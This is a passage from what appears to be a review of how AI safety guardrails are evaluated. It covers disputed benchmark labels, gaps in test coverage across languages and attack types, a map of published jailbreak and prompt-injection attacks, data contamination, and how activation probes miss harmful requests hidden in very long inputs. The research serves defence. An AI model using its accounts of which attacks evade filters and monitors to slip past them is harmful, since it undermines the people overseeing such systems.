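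Some of the changes clearly correct mistakes. BeaverTails had an "unsafe" label on a description of foxglove that mentioned its use in heart medicine and warned that it can be toxic. Other changes are harder to defend. In one HarmBench item, a user asked how to find chop shops (garages that strip stolen cars) in Los Angeles, and the model suggested asking the police, the motor vehicle department and local junkyards. The auditors changed the label from safe to unsafe, reasoning that the answer helps people locate chop shops. In ToxicChat, several changes involved conversations where the chatbot's reply was empty. Under a policy that covers replies, an empty reply is harmless, but the original label may well have described the user's message.

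Suleymanov and colleagues write that such changes don't mean the original benchmark was wrong, although elsewhere they call the disagreements label noise. Their selection of cases also favours CourtGuard. The auditors started from its disagreements with the benchmark labels, so a change normally turned one of its errors into a correct answer, while wrong labels that matched CourtGuard's answers stayed in place. Over all 1,785 items, CourtGuard's accuracy with gpt-oss-20b and two rounds of debate rose from 85.5% to 90.7%. WildGuard's rose from 84.0% to 87.9%, and Llama Guard 4's from 75.5% to 78.4%. A simpler panel of Llama judges was slightly ahead of CourtGuard before the audit, at 85.7%, and 1.5 points behind it afterwards.

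Still, every other system in the comparison also improved, so the changes can't all be quirks of CourtGuard. These systems may agree with the new labels because their makers worked from similar lists of hazards.

Mo and colleagues merged nine datasets under 15 categories of harm. To reduce the influence of any single model, they had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 label all 32,460 items. The three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 items, and those labels stood. Human annotators decided the remaining 12,327. This guards against one company's policy better than using a single teacher model does. But the annotators saw only the disputed items, so any mistake the three models shared went uncorrected in the other 62% of the labels.

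In the same study, nine off-the-shelf guardrails from three families scored between 45% and 77% accuracy on the new labels, with Qwen3Guard-8B at 76%. Mo and colleagues then fine-tuned eight of them on part of the relabelled data, and all eight scored between 87% and 89%. Part of the gain must come from familiarity with the data, because the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of only 36.9 on two sources kept out of training. But if guardrails that looked 30 points apart end up within two points of each other, their original ranking is weak evidence of which one better recognises harm under a policy it has learned.

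A model that relabels data can both correct errors and impose its own policy, and we can't tell from the share of changed labels how much of each it did. A label is a mistake only if it violates the policy its annotator was supposed to apply. By that standard, the foxglove label is probably a mistake, but the labels on the empty ToxicChat replies may not be. A more convincing audit would set the policy in advance and have people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels. The sample would have to include items on which the model agreed with the old label.

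### Finding out what annotators meant

Researchers could also ask annotators to explain their labels, but this is expensive, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each annotator's policy from the labels alone. They listed the topics and behaviours in each conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each annotator, they then fitted a short set of rules that predicts an "unsafe" label from combinations of these features, and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. As a check, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules recovered the difference.

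They applied the method to DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with 123 human ratings each. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some clearly erred by marking a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a harmful remark or asked a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about them, so these annotators weren't necessarily wrong.

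Some differences followed annotators' age or education. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. A majority vote would keep only one of these views, and a guardrail that matched the other would be marked wrong. The rules show what annotators disagree about but not why, so someone has to judge whether a pattern comes from a misunderstanding or a conviction.

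### Labels that carry more than a yes or no

Graded labels are the simplest of the proposed remedies. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, for example, has three levels of severity. With grades in the test set, an evaluator can report clear and doubtful cases separately, instead of leaving out the doubtful ones as Waibl and colleagues did. Grades are less useful if only the guardrail has them. Qwen3Guard gives three answers, but its developers had to reduce them to two to score it on the public benchmarks. A single scale also works only if every policy is simply stricter or looser than another, and the Chinese political prompts are a counterexample.

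Keeping several labels per item lets an evaluator score a guardrail against each group of annotators, or separately on items with high and low agreement. But collecting the labels is expensive. DICES used 43,050 ratings to cover 350 conversations, and most guardrail benchmarks contain far more items than that. The extra labels also preserve annotators' mistakes along with their real disagreements. And the operator still has to choose whose view to enforce, because a filter must either block a message or let it through.

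A more direct remedy is a guardrail that takes the policy as input. CourtGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard both work this way, so an operator can change the rules without retraining them. Evaluators can then give the guardrail the same policy that the annotators used. Suleymanov and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b the MLCommons policy in every test. It classified 91.9% of answers correctly in the collection that people had labeled under that policy, but only 81.1% in the eight benchmarks with their original labels. The accuracy of WildGuard, which has a fixed policy, differed by just 4.5 percentage points between the two collections. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's higher score to the shared policy, but policy can't account for the whole gap because the collections contain different material.

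Another test used an unrelated policy, Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, and 100 edits. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each classified 90 edits correctly, and an ordinary gpt-oss-20b with the same rules in its prompt classified 86. With so few edits, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. A test with only one policy also can't show that a guardrail follows that policy, because a model may recognise most vandalism without reading the rules.

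*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that can show this, though only for images. It combines 265 images with 28 policies, chosen so that nearly every image is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. For example, a medical service may allow nudity that a family service has to block. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and fixed rules turned those facts into a label for each policy, so an image's label can change only because the policy changed. Besides F1, the researchers computed a "policy shift score", which gives credit only if the model being tested handles such a change correctly.

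Many models with a decent F1 ignored the policy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an average F1 of 61.0 but a policy shift score of only 2.4. On one half of the test, it had an F1 of 65.9 and an accuracy of 50%, about what a filter would get by blocking everything. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower average F1, 57.8, but a policy shift score of 45.5. The best score, 72.1, went to a seven-billion-parameter model that Song and colleagues had trained for the task. People who judged the images without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so even labels derived from explicit rules are open to some dispute.

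Scores from a test like this are comparable only for the same policy, because they measure how often a guardrail's verdicts match the ones that policy requires. Another policy requires the opposite verdict on some of the same items, and its rules may be harder to apply because they have more exceptions or depend on context that the guardrail isn't given. A guardrail with 90% accuracy under a difficult policy may therefore be better than one with 95% under an easy policy.

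The ranking of models can also change from one set of policies to another. Song and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model classified 86.3% of cases correctly on policies of the kind used in its training, against 70.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. On 12 policies kept out of its training, Gemini led by 78.3% to 69.9%. The two halves of the test use mostly different images, which may explain part of the reversal. A buyer whose policy resembles neither half can't tell from these results which model to choose, and would have to label some of their own material under their own rules to find out.

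## What test sets leave out, and why blind spots went unseen

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, a buyer couldn't learn from a score how well a system handles material that the test set doesn't contain. The range of material in a test set is its *coverage*, which has at least six axes: type of harm, form of attack, language, length of the exchange and number of turns, medium (text, images or sound), and type of application. A test set can be broad along one axis and narrow along another. BELLS-O has 11 categories of harm and 13 jailbreak techniques, but it contains only text and no conversation longer than one exchange.

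Nobody can test every combination. Crossing BELLS-O's harms and techniques with just four languages, two lengths, two media and two applications would produce 4,576 combinations, or cells. With 100 items in each, the number BELLS-O has per harm category, the test set would need more than 450,000 items. Evaluators therefore have to choose which cells to test, and the average over those cells can be far from a filter's true detection rate. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful items in the tested cells, but a fifth of the harmful messages it receives in use belong to a cell that nobody tested. Its true detection rate could be anywhere between 76% and 96%.

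Results from Singapore show how much one cell can matter. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, ran 13 guardrails on 1,341 texts, each in Singlish (a creole based on English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. These are the F1 scores of four guardrails, with averages over the first two languages and over all four:

| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average of first two | Average of all four |
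|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 73.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 81.7 |

WildGuard would have beaten Llama Guard 4 by about 16 points if the test had covered only Singlish and Chinese, but it trails by about 16 points across all four languages. Its F1 of 2.3 on Tamil means it caught about 1% of the harmful Tamil texts.

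The absolute scores need some caution. About 77% of the texts are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any average in the study. Chua and colleagues also produced about a fifth of the Singlish texts by searching for ones that five guardrails got wrong, and then scored four of those five on the result. But neither problem explains WildGuard's sharp drop in Tamil, because it wasn't one of the five and the other three guardrails in the table scored above 70 on the same texts.

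### A map of published attacks

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious attempt to measure coverage, deals with forms of attack. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took 932 papers from a database of LLM security research and had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack that a user or outsider could carry out on a running model. This produced 6,366 mentions. Many were duplicates under different names (GCG alone had 29), and merging them left 2,521 groups of attacks. The researchers drew up a list of 507 attack types, including 106 that none of the papers mentioned, and had Gemini sort most of the groups into those types.

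They then placed each type in a grid. The four rows stand for what the attacker wants, following STRIDE, a standard list of threats in software security. The six columns stand for the defence that the attack gets around. For example, GCG's strings of characters belong under obfuscation because they get past input filters. The numbers below are attack types, and "tested" marks the cells that at least one of three main benchmarks covers:

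| Attacker's aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Other media | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78, partly tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, partly tested | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Private data | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Two experts checked 200 of Gemini's classifications and judged 92% correct. When they independently sorted 115 attacks, they chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the same cell as Gemini for 80.5% of the 200. These rates are high enough to distinguish regions with many attacks from regions with few, but a count of one or two in a single cell is unreliable.

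Iyer and colleagues determined which cells each benchmark covers by reading its documentation. HarmBench covers four cells, all in the top row and two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents against prompt injection, both cover the same two cells in other rows. Together, the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells (25%), or four if the partly tested cells are excluded. Adding three more jailbreak benchmarks filled no new cells. The paper describes the three main benchmarks as having no cells in common, which is true only when HarmBench is compared with the other two.

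Oddly, the grid also has no attack types for stealing private data through indirect injection, although two of the benchmarks test for it. The researchers probably classified such attacks as control of tools. The boundaries between cells are therefore somewhat arbitrary, but redrawing them would not fill the bottom row, because none of the six benchmarks tests any attack on a model's availability.

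A more serious objection is that the cells aren't equally important. The covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types, which sounds much better than 25%. Iyer and colleagues reply that the number of attack types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. That is fair, but counting every cell equally doesn't measure danger either. Weighting the cells properly would require data on how often people use each kind of attack and how much damage it does, and the grid includes neither.

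The benchmarks in the audit also test models and agents, so the 25% isn't specific to guardrail tests. BELLS-O's jailbreaks would probably fill three cells in the top row, and its prompt injections perhaps one or two more. Some of the empty cells may not matter for a filter. One published attack makes a model produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while its answers stay correct, so an output filter has nothing harmful to catch. A cap on tokens is a more natural defence. Some attacks on model internals require access to the model's weights, and anyone with that access can run the model without the guardrail. Leaving out attacks through other media is harder to justify, because many chatbots accept images and a filter that reads only text can't inspect them.

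### How gaps survive so many tests

Safety tests still have large gaps, even though evaluators have published well over a hundred datasets, partly because they build new tests largely from failures that somebody has already published. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open LLM safety datasets. Of the 59 that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that questions in general model benchmarks also cluster on some topics, and that none of the 194,955 questions tested the ability to evade human oversight.

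Reused items also seem to be easier to detect. Waibl and colleagues took 420 of the harmful requests in BELLS-O from existing datasets and wrote 300 by hand. They report detection rates by origin for 24 systems, all of which did better on the existing items, by a median of about 11 points. Qwen3Guard-8B missed 2.1% of the existing items and 9.0% of the handwritten ones. The two groups differ slightly in their mix of harms, and some of the older items may have been in the systems' training data, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from familiarity. Whatever the cause, nearly all these systems would have scored higher on a test made entirely of existing items.

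Training and test data also tend to share sources. *WildGuardMix*, a training set for guardrails, and *WildJailbreak*, one of the jailbreak datasets in BELLS-O, both draw on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that this may inflate the scores of detectors trained on one and tested on the other. The researchers selected 412 test prompts that share little wording with the training set and use attack strategies missing from it. However, two guardrails that had not trained on WildGuardMix also scored 1.6 and 2.7 points lower on these prompts than on the full test, so the subset seems harder in general and can't isolate the effect of shared sources.

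Shared lists of harms have a similar effect. Waibl and colleagues derived most of their categories from a review of earlier taxonomies, including the one OpenAI developed for its moderation system. This makes sense if the aim is to cover recognised harms. But if all the earlier lists omit some harm, guardrail developers are unlikely to train on it and evaluators are unlikely to test for it, so the omission never shows up as an error.

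Evaluators tend to use short English messages because they take less work to produce. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 113 of the 144 datasets are entirely in English, and very few contain natural conversations between users and models. About half are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Other languages take much more work. To preserve both the meaning and the offensiveness of the Singlish texts, Chua and colleagues had language professionals complete three rounds of selection to produce 20 reference translations per language. GPT-4o mini then translated the full set using those translations as examples.

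Quality control can make the imbalance worse. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) machine-translated policies and dialogues into 11 African languages and discarded pairs with low translation scores. This cut Nyanja from 144 test pairs to 39 and removed Tumbuka altogether. Discarding garbled items was right, but it leaves the least evidence for languages that machine translation handles badly, and guardrails may well struggle with those languages too.

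Averaging can hide a system's blind spots even when a test covers them. Most systems usually miss the ASCII-art prompts in BELLS-O, but these prompts make up only a ninth of one dataset, and the headline jailbreak score is an average over four datasets, so a system that missed every one of them would lose less than three points. To find the weakness, readers would have to look past the ranking to the results for each technique, which Waibl and colleagues also publish.

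### Tests for unfamiliar failures

Dorn and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2024 and proposed three kinds of test. *Established failure tests* reuse existing datasets to compare guardrails on well-known problems. *Emerging failure tests* are small tests of many recent problems, which researchers would gather from papers, online forums and lists of new vulnerabilities. Over time, some of these would join the established tests. *Next-generation architecture tests* are meant to prepare for applications that existing safeguards can't yet supervise, such as groups of cooperating agents. Dorn and colleagues had built only one test by then, which was of this last kind and used records of agents playing text adventures.

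They also suggested keeping some of the emerging tests private and having independent parties run them, so that developers couldn't train on the items. A private test can show how well a guardrail handles attacks its developers hadn't prepared for. Young's 145 new prompts, on which Qwen3Guard-8B did badly, are a small example. They rely on context, whereas the public prompts in the same study are openly harmful and easy to match to a pattern. Keeping tests private is hard, though, because testing a hosted product means sending the prompts to its vendor.

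Dorn and colleagues rightly call the emerging tests a proxy for problems that developers don't know about. If a guardrail catches all 300 items in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of the items the sample was drawn from. But a test can't include an attack that nobody has thought of, so the guardrail's miss rate on that attack could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however large the sample is. Adding more emerging tests gives better information about recent failures, but those failures still aren't a random sample of future ones.

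We also don't know how much future misuse will take forms that nobody has described. In the attack survey, 20.4% of the attacks mentioned in papers from the first half of 2026 were new contributions, up from 14.7% in the second half of 2024. If researchers were running out of new attacks, we would expect that share to fall. This is only rough evidence, because researchers have an incentive to present a variation as a new attack, and what they publish may differ from what attackers use.

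A bad result on unfamiliar tests is therefore more informative than a good one. A guardrail that fails several of them probably depends on patterns it has seen before. One that passes can handle some unfamiliar inputs and deserves more trust than a guardrail nobody has tested this way, but there is no sound way to calculate a maximum failure rate from that result.

### What BELLS-O leaves out

BELLS-O consists mainly of established tests, and Waibl and colleagues are unusually open about what it omits. It has no multi-turn attacks, in which a user works towards a harmful answer over several messages, because each system gives one verdict on one item. It also has no attacks optimised against a particular model, for the reasons given earlier, and no traffic from a live service. It doesn't test guardrails that approve or block an agent's tool calls.

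Most of these exclusions follow from testing the guardrail alone. In a multi-turn attack, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply, so the evaluator has to choose a model to supply the replies. Testing agents also requires tools and surrounding software. Waibl and colleagues argue that a proper test would need a range of models or agent set-ups instead of a fixed dataset. Evaluators could still add recorded attacks to BELLS-O, but the recordings would reflect the models used to make them.

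The plain requests are also almost all in English, and most are short and direct. BELLS-O does not cover harmful material inside long documents, code or instruction files. It is a reasonable guide to the harmful requests that users might type into a company's English customer-service chatbot, but almost nothing in it resembles the work of a coding agent.

Waibl and colleagues left translations into widely used languages out of the jailbreak set because they expected guardrails to handle these easily. The Singapore results suggest that not every guardrail does. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had an F1 of 66.5 on the Singlish texts but 0.6 on the same texts in Chinese.

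### Languages and local knowledge

A good English score is a poor guide to other languages, even for guardrails that accept a written policy. Abdullahi and colleagues started from questions by local experts in six African countries. GPT-5 wrote policies to fit the questions, and other models wrote dialogues that followed or broke them. The researchers then tested 15 models with the texts in English and in ten African languages. F1 scores for the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard were:

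| Model | All in English | African-language dialogue, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The two versions are only about two points apart in English, so nobody could have predicted from the English scores that the larger one would fall 26 points behind when everything was in an African language. Most of its loss appeared when the policy was translated, and an operator could avoid that part by keeping the policy in English.

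Translation errors probably account for some of the drop, since native speakers checked only 20 pairs in each of four languages. The results for guardrails with fixed policies are harder to interpret. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 63.7 to 41.8, but it couldn't use the policies written for this test, and its English score was already low. Its steady results in Singapore show that it isn't weak in every language other than English.

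Claims about multilingual coverage can also be misleading. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French. A collection advertised as having many languages and thousands of examples may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, with a single person checking the labels. Several apparently separate datasets contained the same raw text with new annotations. The audit found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili.

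Onuoha and colleagues link these gaps to weaknesses in the language models themselves. An earlier study found that a 2023 model gave unsafe responses to about 83% of Swahili jailbreaks. When other researchers repeated the work in 2026, single-message attacks had largely stopped working, but multi-turn attacks in languages like Swahili still produced harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers may have fixed what was easy to benchmark, though single-message attacks may also be easier to stop.

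A guardrail that handles a language well can still misread local usage. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for Taiwan, points out that the same word can mean different things in places that share a language. In Singapore, people say they will jump onto the metro tracks when they are only frustrated, and most of the guardrails that Chua and colleagues tested treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm. A test set in standard English would not reveal this false alarm, or a local insult that a guardrail fails to recognise.

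Sometimes a text doesn't contain enough information to judge it. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on chatbot answers for refugees and asylum seekers. Guardrails that read only the text could not check whether a recommended charity existed or a law was still in force, but they often approved such answers anyway. They also gave different scores under identical policies in English and Farsi. At a workshop, 35 participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search. The judges agreed on 90% of verdicts, but in one case the search exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had passed. Someone who labels test items from the text alone could miss the same error, and a guardrail that also missed it would then be scored as correct.

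## Why scores fall on new data

A guardrail can do well on a broad, carefully labelled test and still miss much of what it should catch a few months later. One common reason is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it later receives.

### What can change between the test and real use

Write $x$ for an item, such as a prompt, and $y$ for its correct label. The mix of items and labels in a test set, or in live traffic, can be broken down in two ways:

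$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each prompt occurs, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the rule that labels it harmful or harmless. $p(y)$ gives the prevalence, which is the share of all prompts that are truly harmful, and $p(x\mid y)$ is how often each prompt occurs within the harmful or harmless class.

Scores can fall because the inputs change, even when the labelling rule stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary chatbot requests from 2023 by date and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as newer jailbreaks replaced the ones it had learned.

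The meaning of the label can also change. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested a ProtectAI detector trained to recognise prompt injection. The detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests, which the benchmark also counts as malicious. It may have worked as its makers intended, since a plain request for something harmful isn't an injection. An operator who rewrites a content policy also changes what the label means, even if users behave as before.

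Finally, the prevalence can change. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on 108 agent runs that went wrong and 108 that didn't, then recalculates the results for a setting where only 8.1% of runs go wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and flags 10% of the clean ones. In the test, 90% of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 8.1%, only 44% are, although neither error rate has changed. The 8.1% is an assumption, because it comes from StepShield's own collection of 7,935 runs rather than a live service.

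A lower score on new data doesn't prove that any of these shifts took place. The old test items, or close variants of them, may have been in the system's training data, a problem called *contamination*. In that case the old score was too high, and the new one may be about right. Or the new items may be harder, so that even a guardrail trained on thousands of similar ones would miss more of them. An evaluator can't tell from the two scores which explanation is correct, but the remedies differ. A shift calls for more varied training data, contamination for an uncontaminated test, and harder items for a better detector.

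Training data can contain close matches to test prompts even when a developer never uses the test set for training. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, compared the test prompts in AEGIS 2.0 with the training prompts in WildGuardMix, both widely used public datasets. They found the most similar training prompt for each test prompt, scoring similarity as the number of words the two share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For 10.2% of the test prompts, the score was 0.9 or more. Few of these matches can be coincidences, because 8.8% still matched when the researchers compared pairs of neighbouring words. A developer who trains on WildGuardMix and presents AEGIS 2.0 as unseen data is therefore testing partly on prompts that closely match the training data. Almost no WildGuardMix test prompts had such a match in the AEGIS training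 data.

### Qwen3Guard-8B and the 145 new prompts

Young's study from November 2025 is the best-known example of a guardrail failing on new data. Young ran ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, with 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The overall figure is close to 91.0% because nine in ten prompts were public:

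$$\frac{1300 \times 91.0\% + 145 \times 33.8\%}{1445} \approx 85.3\%$$

An even mix of public and new prompts would give 62.4%, and Qwen3Guard-8B would no longer come first:

| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Young's mix | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 85.3% | 62.4% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 81.0% | 65.9% |
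| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 55.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 48.4% | 38.0% |

Neither mix is the right one in general. An operator would have to know how much of their own traffic resembles each set.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which distorts any comparison of accuracy. By the counts in Young's error analysis, the public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 and 10. Llama Guard 3 8B lets most prompts through, so it gets 97.3% of harmless prompts right but only 21.8% of harmful ones. Its accuracy drops by 26 points on the new set, mostly because that set has so few harmless prompts. The published figures imply that it caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear decline. Qwen3Guard-8B did decline, from catching 90%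 to 91% of the harmful public prompts to catching at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

Young plausibly suggests that contamination may be the cause. Most of the harmful public prompts are known jailbreaks, 500 of them from a collection made in 2022 and 2023, so they had been online for years when Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard. But there is reason to doubt that contamination explains most of the gap, because Qwen3Guard-8B missed only 9% of the handwritten requests in BELLS-O, which were also new but plainly worded. Contamination also can't explain why the ten guardrails together got 96.8% of Young's new business-themed prompts wrong, since it can raise scores on old prompts but doesn't make new ones harder.

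The new prompts are written in a different style, and many place a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company security check. Some of their labels are also open to dispute. One example Young prints is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", a question a new employee might ask on a security course. In another, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to access a vendor database. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people can agree on a label that a guardrail's own policy wouldn't support. Young wrote the prompts to test particular kinds of attack, and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles expected to succeed.

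The new set has only ten harmless prompts, so we also can't tell whether a guardrail that did better there was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones or just flagged more prompts. A filter that flagged everything would score 93.1% on the new set. Even a guardrail that raised no false alarms on the ten harmless prompts could have a false-positive rate as high as 26% on similar prompts.

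Prompt format may account for a little of the gap. Young gave five of the guardrails their instructions in seven formats, and accuracy varied by 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B but by only 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B. These figures cover all 1,445 prompts, though, and only a tenth of those are new, so a 10-point change on the new prompts alone would have moved overall accuracy by one point. Even 10 points would be a small part of a 57-point gap.

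Young also recommends judging guardrails mainly by how little their scores fall on new prompts, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best by this measure, with a drop of 6.5 points. This is poor advice for a buyer, because a guardrail that works badly on both old and new prompts can also show a small drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B got only half of all harmful prompts right. It explicitly allowed 12.5% of them, so it presumably gave no usable verdict on most of the others it got wrong. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

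Young concedes that the study can't prove contamination. To separate the causes, an experiment could take a sample of harmful public requests and add three versions of each: a new request that is equally blunt and on the same topic, the original in a professional setting, and the new request in a professional setting. Every version would need a harmless counterpart, and people who didn't know where the items came from would label all of them under the guardrail's own policy. A lower score on the new blunt requests than on the old ones would suggest contamination, and a lower score on both kinds of professional request would suggest that style was the cause. To find out whether the professional requests are unfamiliar or just harder, a developer would then train two copies of the guardrail, one with similar examples and one without. If the extra examples closed the gap, that would suggest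 the problem was shift. Outsiders could run the score comparisons on any guardrail they can run, but training the two copies requires the training data.

### A Mistral judge on text from a Mistral model

A test can favour a system even if the system's training data contained none of the test items or similar ones. In the first run of BELLS-O, ministral-3b-2512, a small model from Mistral, detected about 97% of harmful content and beat every other system by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues found this suspicious because they had used a modified Mistral model to write the synthetic part of the test.

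The researchers suspected a *fingerprint*, a statistical regularity that a language model leaves in its text and that a related model can detect. To remove it, they trained a model that was not among the systems being tested on pairs of texts, each a passage by a person and a Mistral model's paraphrase of it. The model learned to recover the human wording from the paraphrase. After it rewrote the 380 synthetic harmful requests, the Mistral judge's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. If these rates refer to the 1,100 harmful requests in the input test, about 33 verdicts changed, or nearly 9% of the rewritten requests.

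It is less clear why a fingerprint would make a judge answer "harmful". All the synthetic requests in the input test were harmful, so a classifier trained on this data could learn to associate Mistral's style with harm, but the judge had never trained on it. Perhaps one Mistral model writes harmful requests in the terms that another Mistral model most readily associates with harm. That would still inflate the score, without the judge recognizing the author.

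The check is also limited because Waibl and colleagues looked only at how scores changed and had no separate way to measure the fingerprint. Another limit is that rewriting can change what a request says. In one of their examples, a user's announcement of a plan to overdose on cough syrup became a question about how much cold medicine to take so as not to wake up. The other systems' scores stayed steady, which suggests that the rewriting didn't make the requests harder in general, but a small judge might be more sensitive to such changes than a large one.

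After the rewriting, 20 of 24 systems still did slightly better on the synthetic requests than on the others. The median advantage across all 24 was 2.8 points. Mistral's models had an advantage of 1.2 to 4.9 points, similar to the rest, so there is no sign that they still benefit more than others. But a rewriting model can leave traces of its own style in the text. For the test of model answers, Waibl and colleagues used a rewriter based on Meta's Llama 2, and one of the guardrails they tested was Meta's Llama Guard 4.

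A stronger test would have models from several companies write requests on the same topics and judges from the same companies classify all of them. The test would reveal a fingerprint if each judge did better on text from its own model family than expected from the judge's overall accuracy and the text's general difficulty.

### Gemini probes that failed on long inputs

Young's two sets of prompts differ in many ways at once. Kramár and colleagues isolated one change, the length of the input, in their study of activation probes for Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks placed before, after or inside large collections of code. The harmless long prompts, built in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

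| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

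The linear probe fails because it averages over all tokens, so a harmful request that takes up 500 of 900,000 tokens contributes only one part in 1,800 to the final score. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look important, but it still divides by the total weight of all tokens. Even if each harmful token counted a hundred times as much as any other token, the request would supply only about 5% of the score.

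We can be fairly sure that this was a shift and not just a harder task, because training the attention probe on long inputs as well reduced its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%. The activations must already have contained the necessary information. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training, and working around that made training 22 times as costly.

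The cheaper remedy was to change how the probe combines its scores. The MultiMax probe has several scoring units, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results, so harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. But longer inputs also provide more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a chance $q$ of triggering the probe, the chance that a harmless input of $n$ tokens does so is

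$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a million, the probability is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. One version of the MultiMax probe flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token counts for less. It did almost as well as the probe trained on long inputs. The published percentages fit a set of about 231 long attacks, so the difference between 3.03% and 1.34% is about four attacks.

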